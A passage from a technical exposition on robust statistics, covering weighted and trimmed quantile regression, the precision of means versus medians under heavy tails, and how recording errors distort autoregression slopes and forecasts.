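The jump happens because two very different lines have almost the same total absolute error, as in Víšek's 12-point example. Ellis concludes that median regression is a doubtful tool for exploring data. We can't tell from the dimension of the unstable set how often real data come close to it, although a larger set makes this more likely. When data follow one line with noise around it, the fit has no second line to jump to. The risk is greatest when the data mix two groups with different slopes, in which case a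 single line would be a poor summary anyway.

### Weighting by distance

The simplest way to limit the effect of a leverage point is to multiply its loss by a weight $w(x)$ that shrinks as $x$ moves away from the bulk of the data. The influence function becomes

$$IF(x,y) = D_w^{-1}\, w(x)\, x\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x'\beta_\tau\}\big), \qquad D_w = E\big[w(X)\, f(X'\beta_\tau \mid X)\, XX'\big] .$$

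The influence function of weighted quantile regression is bounded in both $x$ and $y$ if $w(x)\,x$ is bounded. *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) uses the weight $\min\{1, b/\lVert x\rVert\}$ for Huber's loss, so a point's weighted predictor vector can't be longer than $b$. The computation stays the same, because weighting a row is the same as multiplying its outcome and predictors by $w$. The paper reports no known practical rule for choosing the best weights.

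Weighting makes the slope estimate less precise, because a distant point with a correct predictor value is the most informative point for the slope, and down-weighting it loses some of that information. We can calculate the trade-off between protection and precision for median regression with one normal predictor and no intercept, with $b$ measured in standard deviations of the predictor.

| Weight | Extra variance of the slope on clean data | Share of bad rows that breaks the fit |
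|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | any share |
| $\min\{1, 2/\lvert x\rvert\}$ | 1% | 28% |
| $\min\{1, 1/\lvert x\rvert\}$ | 11% | 39% |
| $1/\lvert x\rvert$ | 57% | 50% |

The last row weights every ratio $y_i/x_i$ equally, so the estimate is the ordinary median of the ratios. In the five-point example with the last point recorded as (50, 11), it is 2.0. A mild cutoff has almost no downside here and provides a good deal of protection.

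With several predictors, we first have to decide which points are far from the rest. The usual distance measures rely on the mean and spread of the predictors, so a group of leverage points can inflate the spread and go undetected. Giloni, Simonoff and Sengupta (2005), in *Robust Weighted LAD Regression*, avoid this by measuring distance from the 60% of observations closest to the medians of the predictors. SAS's *The QUANTREG Procedure* flags leverage points using distances based on robust estimates of the centre and spread.

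Giloni and colleagues applied their weights to data on 47 stars, with temperature as the predictor and light intensity as the outcome. Four red giants have low temperatures but high light intensity. The plain median-regression line tilts towards the giants but has not broken down, which would take five bad outcomes out of 47 (10.6%). The weighted line follows the other 43 stars and would break down only at 14 bad outcomes (29.8%). When the researchers raised the intensity of six stars, the plain line followed the outliers much as the OLS line did, while the weighted line stayed with most of the data.

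In the simulations without outliers, the weighted estimate had the highest variance of the four methods compared. Its breakdown point also falls as predictors are added. With 1,000 observations, 20 predictors and 20% leverage points, the breakdown point was below 2%, although the weighted estimate still beat a leading high-breakdown method when the outliers at those points were large.

### When distant points help

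Down-weighting is the wrong choice if the predictors are reliable. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies data with correct normal predictors, where a share $\varepsilon$ of the outcomes is arbitrarily corrupted and the corruption may depend on the predictors. For one predictor and noise of size $\sigma$, median regression has an error of about $\sigma(1/\sqrt n + \varepsilon)$, and more data does not reduce the $\sigma\varepsilon$ term.

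The error falls if we keep only the observations with $|x| \ge t$. Bad outcomes can shift the height of the line by a certain amount, and the same shift in height at a larger $|x|$ means a smaller error in the slope. With $n(t)$ observations left, the slope error is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(t)}} + \varepsilon\right) .$$

If we raise $t$ slowly as the sample grows, the error can go to zero even if 10% of the outcomes are always bad. The error shrinks slowly, though. With a million observations and 10% bad outcomes, the recommended cutoff is only 2.1 standard deviations, which roughly halves the part of the error due to contamination. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm with a feasible running time can achieve this improvement when there are many predictors.

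The choice of weights therefore depends on how the predictors arise. A researcher can trust doses set in an experiment but not survey answers. In a forecasting model that uses past values of the series as predictors, a bad outcome becomes a bad predictor one step later.

### Trimming

We can also discard the points that fit worst, rather than judging points by their predictors. *A fresh view on Least Quantile of Squares Regression* (2024) names the least trimmed quantile regression of Neykov and co-authors as one such method. *Beta quantile regression for robust estimation of uncertainty* (2023) describes the procedure, which fits the quantile line to $C$ randomly chosen observations, keeps the $C$ observations with the smallest pinball loss, refits, and repeats until the loss settles.

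The result depends on the starting subset. If that subset includes a bad leverage point, the point can pull the line onto itself, which makes its loss tiny, so the procedure keeps it. Running the procedure from many starting subsets and choosing the fit with the lowest total loss reduces this risk but takes more computation.

Trimming also moves the target if the data are clean. Suppose we want the 0.9-quantile of standard normal data and discard 5% of the observations. The pinball loss weights points above the estimate nine times as heavily as points below it, so almost all the discarded points come from the top. The 0.9-quantile of the remaining data is the 0.855-quantile of the full data, which is 1.06 instead of 1.28. If the top 5% really are errors, trimming them gives the right answer, so the analyst needs to know roughly how many errors there are. The median avoids this problem when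 the noise is symmetric, because trimming then removes points equally from both sides.

Trimming goes back to Rousseeuw's 1984 work on least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of roughly the smallest half of the squared residuals. Fox and Weisberg recommend avoiding such very high-breakdown fits unless we are confident that the model is correct. A fit that ignores nearly half the data can't reveal that those data follow a curve instead of a line.

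### Changing the loss

Median regression weights observations by $|x_i'g|$ because its loss grows in proportion to the residual. Mizera and Müller show that if the loss grows like the $r$-th power of the residual, with $r$ between 0 and 1, the weights become $|x_i'g|^r$. If the loss grows like a logarithm, as the Cauchy loss does, $r$ is zero and every observation with $x_i'g \neq 0$ counts equally. When the predictors are correct, such a loss reaches the highest breakdown point of any estimator whose coefficients change by $b$ when we add $x_i'b$ to the outcomes. *Adaptive Redescending Regression with $q$-Polynomial Losses* (2026) draws the same contrast between Cauchy-type losses and the absolute and Huber losses.

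The search can stop at a wrong solution, as with Hampel's estimator, whose $\psi$ returns to zero. Mizera and Müller report examples in which the lowest minimum of the total loss withstands almost 50% bad outcomes, but a change to a single outcome moves another local minimum to infinity. These symmetric losses also estimate the centre of the outcomes, not the 0.9-quantile.

In *Robust regression quantiles*, Adrover, Maronna and Yohai (2004) designed estimates for any quantile level that resist leverage points and attain the maximum breakdown point for the problem. In their simulations, these generally outperformed other robust quantile estimates.

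Ordinary quantile regression limits the effect of extreme outcomes, and Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression*, aim to remove it. Bayesian versions usually assume noise with an asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\rho_\tau(u)}$, because the coefficients that maximize the likelihood are then the quantile-regression estimates. Han and colleagues mix this distribution with one whose tails shrink only slightly faster than $1/|u|$. As an outcome becomes more extreme, its contribution to the likelihood depends less on the coefficients, and in the limit not at all.

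The assumed noise has its $\tau$-th quantile at zero, but the fitted intercept can still be wrong if the real noise has a different shape. Han and colleagues correct the intercept by recomputing the $\tau$-th quantile of the residuals after setting aside the extreme outcomes. The error of their estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/3}(\log n)^{-2/3}$ instead of the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.0106 and 0.0100 for 10,000 observations, and 0.0017 and 0.0010 for a million.

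The more serious problem is that, in large samples, the standard 95% credible intervals almost never contain the true slope, because they shrink much faster than the estimation error. Han and colleagues therefore had to construct a separate calibration method. Their theory also assumes bounded predictors, so it doesn't guarantee protection against leverage points.

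## What does the influence function say about precision when the tails are heavy?

Even when every number in the data is correct and the extreme values belong to the population, each observation moves the estimate, and a different sample would have produced a different estimate. The larger these movements are, the less precise the estimate is.

### From influence to variance

The sample's distribution $F_n$ differs slightly from the population's distribution $F$. Applying the linear approximation to that difference gives

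$$T(F_n) - T(F) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} IF(Y_i) .$$

The estimate's error is therefore roughly the average of $n$ independent influences. These influences have mean zero under $F$, so the variance of the estimate is about $E[IF(Y)^2]/n$, as Loh shows for estimators in general.

For the mean, $IF(y) = y - \mu$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/n$, which is exact. For a quantile, a share $1-\tau$ of the data has influence $\tau/f(q_\tau)$ and a share $\tau$ has influence $-(1-\tau)/f(q_\tau)$, so

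$$E[IF^2] = \frac{(1-\tau)\,\tau^2 + \tau\,(1-\tau)^2}{f(q_\tau)^2} = \frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{f(q_\tau)^2} .$$

Nagy notes that this holds when the density is positive and continuous at the quantile. It doesn't matter how far out the extremes lie, and the variance of the data need not be finite.

Counting observations gives the same formula. Among 1,000 standard normal observations, the number below the population's 0.9-quantile has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 9.5$. Neighbouring observations there are about 0.0057 apart, so the sample quantile has a standard error of about $9.5 \times 0.0057 \approx 0.054$. Bahadur (1966) proved that the quantile's error is proportional to this count's deviation from its mean, up to a remainder that vanishes faster than $1/\sqrt n$. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (Labo, 2024) builds on this result.

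High outliers making up 1% of the data also happen to move this quantile by 0.054. With 100,000 observations, the standard error falls to 0.005, but the outliers still move the quantile by 0.054.

Every observation has the same absolute influence on the median, so the median's standard error is the gross-error sensitivity divided by $\sqrt n$. For standard normal data it is $1.25/\sqrt n$.

### The price of the median, and when it pays

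In a symmetric distribution, the mean and the median estimate the same number, so we can compare their variances fairly. The table gives each estimator's variance multiplied by $n$, and includes Huber's estimator with a cutoff of 1.5 for comparison. In Tukey's mixture, 90% of the observations are standard normal and 10% are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

| Distribution | Mean | Median | Huber, k = 1.5 |
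|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2 | 1.78 | 1.43 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Tukey's mixture | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.30 |

For normal data, the median needs 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. For Student's t distribution, whose tail index equals its degrees of freedom, the median is more precise than the mean below 4.68 degrees of freedom, according to the blog post *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* (2009). As the degrees of freedom fall towards 2, the mean's variance grows without limit while the median's approaches $2/n$.

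John Tukey used his mixture to show that a few imprecise observations are enough to spoil the mean's precision. At 10% contamination, the mean and median have practically equal asymptotic variances, 1.800 and 1.803, although Hampel describes the mean as worse. If the imprecise observations have five times the usual standard deviation, the median matches the mean's precision when they make up less than 3% of the data. At ten times, about 0.6% is enough. Nagy plots the density of a mixture with 15% of the points at three times the standard deviation, and it is hard to tell from a normal curve by eye.

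Estimates of spread are even more fragile. An observation's influence on the variance grows with its squared distance from the mean, so the average squared influence involves fourth powers. The astronomer Arthur Eddington preferred to measure spread by the average absolute deviation. In the 1920s R. A. Fisher favoured the standard deviation because the average absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient for normal data. Hampel reports that in Tukey's model the standard deviation's advantage disappears once 0.18% of the observations come from the wider distribution.

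Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys, who analysed nine long series of careful observations and concluded that their errors looked like t distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. In that range the mean is 80% to 93% as efficient as the best possible estimator. The median's variance is 4% larger than the mean's at 5 degrees of freedom and 29% larger at 9, so these figures don't support replacing the mean with the median for careful measurements. Huber's estimator does better than both at 5 degrees of freedom, and its variance is only 4% larger than the mean's for normal data.

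Hampel proved that, for normal data, Huber's estimator has the smallest variance among estimators of the centre whose influence stays within a given limit. The median is the extreme case of Huber's estimator, with the tightest possible limit and the largest variance in that family.

A bounded $\psi$ also limits the loss of precision when we don't know the shape of the tails. Suppose 90% of the data are standard normal and the other 10% follow an unknown distribution that is symmetric around the same centre. The mean's variance can be arbitrarily large, while the median's is at most $1.57/(0.9^2 n) = 1.94/n$. Loh derives such a bound for bounded $\psi$-functions in general, and the bound for Huber's estimator with a cutoff of 1.5 is $1.52/n$.

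The influence functions also give the covariance between the mean and median of the same sample, which is the average product of their influences divided by $n$. Labo calculates that the correlation between the two estimates is 0.80 for normal data, 0.45 for a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 3$, and only 0.06 with $\alpha = 2.01$. When the tail is that heavy, most of the mean's error comes from a few large values, whose size does not affect the median.

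### When the variance is infinite

If the tail index $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but $\sigma^2$ is infinite, so $\sigma^2/n$ no longer measures precision. The sample mean still converges to the true mean, but more slowly. We can find the rate from the largest observation. In a sample of $n$, about one observation exceeds $x$ when $n x^{-\alpha}$ is about 1, so the largest is of the order of $n^{1/\alpha}$. Its contribution to the mean is that size divided by $n$:

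$$\frac{n^{1/\alpha}}{n} = n^{-(1-1/\alpha)} .$$

The remaining observations, those below $n^{1/\alpha}$, contribute an error of the same order. Their variance is about $n^{2/\alpha-1}$, and dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$ again.

*Extending Subsampling to Sequential Stopping* (2026) states that the sum of the deviations from the mean, divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$ times a factor that varies more slowly than any power of $n$, converges to a stable law, a distribution that has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$. *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean* (2014) attributes the theory to Gnedenko and Kolmogorov and lists the Pareto, Student t and Fréchet distributions among those it covers.

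The quantile keeps its usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for every $\alpha$, so four times as much data always halves its error in large samples.

| Tail index α | Mean's error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the mean's error | Data needed to halve a quantile's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | $n^{-0.50}$ | 4 times | 4 times |
| 1.9 | $n^{-0.47}$ | 4.3 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 | $n^{-0.33}$ | 8 times | 4 times |
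| 1.2 | $n^{-0.17}$ | 64 times | 4 times |
| 1.1 | $n^{-0.09}$ | 2,048 times | 4 times |

The usual error bars for the mean also fail. The sum of squared deviations converges to a stable law with index $\alpha/2$, so the estimated variance remains random even in very large samples. The ratio of the mean's error to its estimated standard error therefore has a non-normal limit, and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean does not have 95% coverage.

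For $\alpha = 1$ the mean doesn't exist, and averaging doesn't improve precision because the average of any number of Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them. For $\alpha < 1$, averaging reduces precision. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that, when the centre of symmetric stable noise is estimated by a weighted average, equal weights are then the least precise choice and become less precise as $n$ increases. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average of 100 observations is spread 100 times as widely as a single one. The median of Cauchy data has a variance of about $2.47/n$ in large samples. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) reports that the median's variance is finite for $n \geq 5$.

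### Large samples that are not large enough

A finite variance guarantees the $\sqrt n$ rate only asymptotically. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, reports that averaging 100 observations reduces the mean's average absolute error by a factor of 10 for normal data, 8.2 for a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, and 3.5 for a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.5$.

Taleb also claims that a mean based on 30 normal observations is as reliable as one based on 120 observations from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The 120 is too high because his conversion formula doesn't follow from his definition, which gives about 45 with his own tabulated values. The ratio of the two sample sizes tends to 1.57 in large samples, since the variance is finite. His qualitative point still holds, as skewed distributions converge more slowly than symmetric ones with the same tail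 index.

Heavy tails also reduce the precision of extreme quantiles, although they leave the rate unchanged. Putting the Pareto density into the variance formula gives the standard error as a proportion of the quantile:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{n(1-\tau)}} .$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, $\tau = 0.99$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error is 21% of the quantile's value. The true quantile is 21.5, and about 95% of samples would give an estimate between 14 and 32. The standard error depends mainly on the number of observations beyond the quantile, which is about ten here. Reducing the standard error to 5% would take about 17,600 observations in total. The median of the same distribution has a standard error of 2.1% of its value at $n = 1{,}000$.

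The mean of this distribution is 3. With 1,000 observations, the stable limit gives the sample mean an average absolute error of about 11%, compared with about 17% for the 0.99-quantile. The quantile's error shrinks faster, but relative to the value being estimated, it is the smaller of the two only beyond roughly 10,000 observations. This isn't a reason to choose one over the other, since they measure different things, but it shows that a faster rate may not mean a smaller error.

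The analyst also has to estimate the quantile's standard error, which depends on the unknown density $f(q_\tau)$. *Background*, in the manual for the statistics package EViews, describes the same problem for quantile regression. If the density at the quantile regression line is the same for every predictor value, the coefficients' variance is given by the OLS formula with $\tau(1-\tau)/f^2$ in place of the error variance. EViews can estimate $1/f$ from the difference between two nearby quantiles, or avoid estimating it by resampling the data. Both methods have few observations to use in a heavy tail.

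### Where the quantile's rate fails

The $\sqrt n$ rate requires a positive density at the quantile. Suppose the density at distance $x$ from the median falls to zero like $x^\gamma$ as $x$ shrinks. The share of data between the median and a point $x$ away is then proportional to $x^{\gamma+1}$. Sampling error in that share is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the error in the median is of order $n^{-1/(2\gamma+2)}$, which is $n^{-1/3}$ for $\gamma = 1/2$ and $n^{-1/4}$ for $\gamma = 1$. The $n^{-1/4}$ rate is slower than the mean's for any tail index above 4/3.

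*Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) simulates these cases with samples of 100 to 1,000. Subsampling, which estimates the uncertainty by recomputing the median on smaller samples, reached nominal coverage only when $\gamma = 0$ and the sample was large. The paper's method, based on an even split of the data, worked in all three cases without requiring the value of $\gamma$, though its intervals were wider.

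If the density is zero across an interval, as in the earlier example of two clusters with an empty gap between them, the sample median may not converge. Nagy shows that with an odd sample size it lies in whichever cluster contains more observations, and it keeps switching between them as the sample grows. The mean of the same data converges to 0 at the usual rate.

### How often does an estimate miss by a very large amount?

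Variance describes typical errors. He and colleagues study the rare large ones in a sample of fixed size. For errors distributed symmetrically around the true value $\theta$, their measure compares the probability that an estimate $T_n$ misses by more than $a$ with the probability that a single observation does:

$$B = \lim_{a \to \infty} \frac{-\log P(|T_n - \theta| > a)}{-\log P(Y - \theta > a)} .$$

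If an observation's tail shrinks like $a^{-\alpha}$, the estimate's tail shrinks like $a^{-B\alpha}$, so a larger $B$ makes very large errors much rarer. For any reasonable estimator that shifts with the data, $B$ lies between 1 and $n$.

Under power-law errors, $B$ is 1 for the mean, however many observations we have. One observation larger than about $na$ is enough to move the mean by $a$, and the probability of that decays in $a$ at the same power-law rate as the tail of a single observation. The median of an odd number of observations can miss by more than $a$ only if more than half of them miss by more than $a$ on the same side, so its $B$ is $(n+1)/2$. With five Cauchy observations, $B$ is 1 for the mean and 3 for the median.

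| Size of the miss | One observation | Mean of five | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 0.061% |
| More than 100 | 0.64% | 0.64% | 0.000064% |

For the mean, an error larger than 100 is ten times rarer than an error larger than 10. For the median, it is almost a thousand times rarer. At $n = 5$ the median's tail index is 3, three times that of a single observation, so its variance is finite. At $n = 3$ the index is 2 and the variance is infinite.

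He and colleagues prove the same result for OLS, and conclude that under power-law errors its tail performance with $n$ observations is no better than with one. Tail performance here means how fast the probability of a miss falls as the size of the miss grows. More data doesn't change that rate, but it does lower the probability. When $\alpha$ is above 1, the chance that the mean misses by more than a large $a$ is about $n^{1-\alpha}$ times the chance for a single observation. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1,000 observations, the mean's huge misses are about 32 times rarer.

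For normal errors the mean does better instead, since its $B$ is $n$ and the median's is $(n+1)/2$. But any share of power-law contamination, however small, gives the whole distribution a power-law tail and reduces the mean's $B$ from $n$ to 1.

The measure $B$ is closely related to the breakdown point. Let $m$ be the number of bad values at which an estimate breaks down. For estimators of a centre that shift with the data and never fall when an observation rises, He and colleagues prove that $B$ is at least $m$ and at most $n - m + 1$. The breakdown point describes worst cases, but it thus also indicates how improbable a huge error is when all the data are genuine.

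In regression, $B$ also depends on the predictors. For OLS with normal errors, $B$ is $1/h$, where $h$ is the largest weight any observation has in its own fitted value. If one leverage point makes $h = 0.5$, $B$ is 2 even with a million observations. For median regression under power-law errors, with equally spaced predictors and no intercept, $B$ is at least about $0.29n$, which matches the estimator's breakdown point.

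Robust estimation can't remove a power-law tail entirely. Since $B$ can't exceed $n$, the tail index of an estimate can't exceed $n\alpha$. Jurečková makes the same point for observations whose tail indices differ.

Extreme quantiles gain much less than the median. For the $\tau$-th quantile line with an intercept, He and colleagues show that $B$ is at most $\lfloor n\min(\tau, 1-\tau) \rfloor + 1$. For the 0.99-quantile, this limit is 11 with 1,000 observations and 1 with fewer than 100, the same as for OLS under power-law errors.

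## How does an outlier reach a forecast, and do quantile forecasts hold up better?

A regression forecast multiplies fitted coefficients by the latest values of the predictors, and a bad number can get into either factor. Suppose the true slope is $b$ and the fitted slope is $\hat b$. The latest predictor value is $x$, but someone has recorded it as $x + \delta$. The forecast then differs from the one we should have made by

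$$\hat b\,(x+\delta) - b\,x = (\hat b - b)\,x + \hat b\,\delta .$$

The first term comes from past outliers that distorted the slope. The second comes from the bad latest value, which passes through to the forecast even if the slope is exactly right. The limited influence of quantile regression helps only with the first term, and only against vertical outliers, since a wrong predictor value can move a fitted quantile line without limit.

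In a time series, the predictors are often earlier outcomes. Li, Li and Tsai (2018), in *Quantile correlations and quantile autoregressive modeling*, define a quantile autoregression as a model in which the $\tau$-th quantile of the next value, given the past, is an intercept plus a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values. The intercept and the weights can vary with $\tau$.

Each observation serves once as the outcome and then $p$ times as a predictor, so a vertical outlier becomes a leverage point one period later. To choose the number of lags $p$, Li and colleagues use a quantile correlation, which depends on the full value of the predictor but only on whether the outcome falls above or below its quantile. Their large-sample theorem for this correlation therefore requires a finite fourth moment of the predictor but no finite moments of the outcome. A series with a tail index of 2.7, roughly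 that of daily losses on the S&P 500, doesn't have a finite fourth moment.

### One recording error in an autoregression

Consider a first-order autoregression whose mean we know to be zero,

$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

where the innovations $e_t$, the new shocks in each period, are standard normal. The values $y_t$ have a variance of $1/(1-0.8^2) \approx 2.78$. We have 100 observations, and someone has recorded one of them 20 units too high.

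The bad value first enters the regression as an outcome, with the previous, ordinary value as its predictor. If that predictor is 1.33 units from zero, the average distance, the bad value shifts the OLS slope by about 0.1 and the median-regression slope by about 0.006. Both slopes shift up if the predictor is positive and down if it is negative.

One period later, the bad value is the predictor. The recording error did not affect the process, so the next outcome is an ordinary number near zero, but the true line would predict about 16 from a predictor of 20.

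The OLS slope is $\sum y_t y_{t-1} / \sum y_{t-1}^2$, which is about $222/278 = 0.8$ for clean data. The error adds $20^2 = 400$ to the denominator and 20 times the sum of the two neighbouring values to the numerator. The numerator term is zero on average, so the slope falls to about $222/678 = 0.33$. In *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios*, Montañés and Ruiz (2026) write out the same calculation for any lag. It implies that one sufficiently large error drives every sample autocorrelation towards zero.

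The median-regression slope is a weighted median of the ratios $y_t/y_{t-1}$, with weights $|y_{t-1}|$. The good observations have a total weight of about 133. The bad predictor value adds a weight of 20 at a ratio near zero, so the slope falls to about 0.71, where the ratios above and below it have equal total weight.

The table repeats the calculation for errors of other sizes, leaving out ordinary sampling error. The last two columns give the mean squared error of one-step forecasts when the latest value is correct. The best possible value is 1, and always forecasting zero would give 2.78.

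| Size of the recording error | OLS slope | Median-regression slope | Forecast error, OLS | Forecast error, median regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 2.44 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.68 | 2.30 |
| 200 | 0.01 | about 0 | 2.75 | 2.78 |

Median regression is far better than least squares for errors between about 10 and 50, which is 6 to 30 times the standard deviation of the series. Beyond about 106, the single bad predictor value outweighs all the good observations combined, and the line passes through the bad point. An error of 200 reduces the slope to zero, making the median forecast as useless as the least-squares one. A misplaced decimal point can easily produce an error that large when the mean of the series is far from zero.

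An unweighted median of the ratios avoids this. Leonid Hurwicz proposed it for the first-order autoregression in 1950, and Montañés and Ruiz extend it to other lags. The bad value affects two of the 100 ratios whatever its size, so it can't move the slope by more than about 0.02. But for clean normal data the variance of this estimate is 2.47 times that of OLS, so Montañés and Ruiz also propose more efficient estimators that use the same ratios.

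They apply one of these to real series, where it can show less or more dependence than the ordinary estimates. For daily returns on the IBEX35, the index of the Madrid stock exchange, several ordinary sample autocorrelations are statistically significant but none of the robust ones are. For quarterly US economic growth, the ordinary estimates show very weak dependence on the past and the robust ones show more. A single outlier hides dependence, as in the example above, but two can create it, because their product enters the autocorrelation at the lag that separates them. Two values of 20 in a series of 100 otherwise independent standard normal values give a spurious autocorrelation of about $400/900 = 0.44$ at that lag.

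### When the latest value is the bad one

Suppose instead that the recording error of 20 is in the last observation. No later outcome exists yet, so the fit has not used the bad value as a predictor, and both slopes are close to 0.8. Each forecast is the recorded value times the slope, so both are about 16 too high.

Forecasts of other quantiles move by the same amount. If the true latest value is zero, a central 80% forecast interval should run from −1.28 to 1.28, but it runs from about 14.7 to 17.3, and the next outcome will almost certainly fall outside it. The error shrinks only as fast as the series' dependence on its past. It is $20 \times 0.8^h$ for the forecast $h$ periods ahead, which takes 14 periods to fall below 1.

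A more accurate slope carries more of a new error into the forecast. If an earlier error of 20 has already pulled the OLS slope down to 0.33, OLS carries about 6.6 of a new error of 20 into the forecast, while median regression, with a slope of 0.71, carries 14.2.

The remedy has to act on the inputs. *Robust Estimation for ARMA Models* (Muler, Peña and Yohai, 2009) describes a filter that compares each new value with its forecast. If the difference is at most two standard deviations, the filter leaves the value alone. Between two and three, it keeps only part of the difference, and beyond three it replaces the value with the forecast. In the example, the filter discards the bad reading and uses 0.8 times the value before it. The next forecast then misses only the effect of the latest innovation, and its mean squared error is $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$, compared with 257 without the filter.

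However, the latest value might really have jumped by 20. Time-series statisticians call this an innovation outlier, while an additive outlier affects a reading but not the process. After a real jump, the next value will be near 16, as the unfiltered forecast predicts, and the filtered forecast will have the mean squared error of 257. We can't distinguish the two cases from the series alone until the next value arrives.

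Real shocks are also much less of a problem than recording errors for estimating the slope of an autoregression. After a real jump of 20, the next values are close to 16, 12.8 and so on, which follow the true line. These good leverage points reduce the standard error of the OLS slope from 0.06 to about 0.03. Muler and colleagues note that ordinary M-estimators cope with innovation outliers, and that their coefficient estimates can even converge faster than usual when the innovations have infinite variance.

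### One bad value, many bad rows

With $p$ lags, one additive outlier spoils up to $p + 1$ rows of the regression. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the values is bad, at random times, the share of rows with at least one bad number is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{p+1} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 5\%$ this is about 10% with one lag, 23% with four, and 49% with twelve, a natural choice for monthly data.

Models with a moving-average part, in which the current value also depends on past innovations, are even more fragile. The analyst has to reconstruct the innovations from the data, and each reconstruction uses the previous one. Muma and Zoubir (2016), in *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation*, plot an example with two lags and a moving-average coefficient of 0.9. Their recursion implies that an error of size 1 in one observation produces errors of 1, 1.29 and 1.46 in the first three reconstructed innovations.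 The error then shrinks by a tenth each period and is still about 0.5 twelve periods after the bad observation.

Outliers that arrive in a run have a different effect from isolated ones. Muma and Zoubir call these patchy outliers, and they list holidays and strikes among the causes of outliers in electricity consumption. Suppose that in the autoregression above, five consecutive readings are all 20 too high. Each of the last four follows a reading with the same error, so its ratio is close to 1, and only the reading after the run has a ratio near zero. The median-regression slope rises to about 0.95. The OLS slope stays at 0.80 because the upward and downward pulls happen to cancel for a run of this length, so median regression does worse here.

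### A robust loss is not enough

Muler and colleagues measured how much a robust loss helps when the predictors are lagged outcomes. They simulated 200 observations from a first-order autoregression with slope 0.5, 500 times. In the contaminated versions, every tenth observation was too high by 4 or 6 standard deviations of the innovations. The table gives the typical error in the estimated slope, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

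| Method | No outliers | Outliers of size 4 | Outliers of size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood for normal data | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Robust loss | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Detect outliers, remove them, refit | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Robust loss with cleaned lags | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

A typical error of 0.5 would mean an estimated slope of zero. The robust loss in the second row is flat for residuals beyond three standard deviations, so a distant outcome has no influence. It protects against vertical outliers better than the pinball loss does, yet it barely helped. The fourth method uses the same loss but computes each residual from cleaned lagged values, so one bad reading spoils one residual instead of two. It did worse with outliers of size 4 than of size 6, probably because some of the smaller ones look like ordinary large innovations.

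The two robust methods have the same influence function. Muler and colleagues explain that the two estimates coincide in large samples when the share of outliers is very small, so their derivatives at zero contamination are equal. But with 10% contamination, one estimate is wrong by 0.36 and the other by 0.07. They conclude that the influence function may be a poor guide to robustness in time series once the share of outliers is more than negligible, and they compare methods by the largest error that a given share of outliers can cause.

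In an autoregression, additive outliers usually cause breakdown by driving the slope to zero instead of infinity. A zero slope looks unremarkable, so someone watching for absurd coefficients will not notice the breakdown.

Muler and colleagues fit a two-lag model to monthly data on residential telephone extensions from 1966 to 1973, after subtracting the value from a year earlier. The coefficient on the second lag was −0.17 with maximum likelihood and 0.36 with their method. The typical residual was 1.70 for maximum likelihood and 1.24 for their method, measured by a median so that outliers don't dominate it. Detecting and removing outliers fit worst, with a typical residual of 1.86. These residuals are in-sample, so they don't measure forecast error.

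### Forecasts with guaranteed bounds

The limited influence of a vertical outlier is what we need in one forecasting problem. *Residual Distribution Predictive Systems* (Allen, Pescara and Ziegel, 2025) studies a common method for forecasting a whole distribution. The method fits a regression, makes a point forecast for the new case, and adds each past residual to that forecast to get a spread of possible outcomes.

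To guarantee that the probabilities are reliable, the method adds the new case to the sample with each possible value $y'$ of its unknown outcome, refitting the regression and recomputing the distribution each time. The lowest and highest probabilities across these refits are the bounds. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the bounds always contain a distribution whose forecast intervals have the right coverage.

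The bounds are useful only if they are close together, which depends on how far one arbitrary outcome can move the fit. For OLS, the gap between the new case's fitted value and any past case's is linear in $y'$. Since $y'$ can be any number, the gap is typically unlimited and the bounds are useless.

Suppose we fit a model without an intercept to 100 past cases, with a standard normal predictor and noise of standard deviation 1, and the new case has a predictor value of 2. If a past case has the same predictor value, each unit of its outcome $y'$ changes the OLS forecast by about 0.04, so an outcome of 1,000 changes it by nearly 40. With median regression, no value of $y'$ can change the forecast by more than about 0.05.

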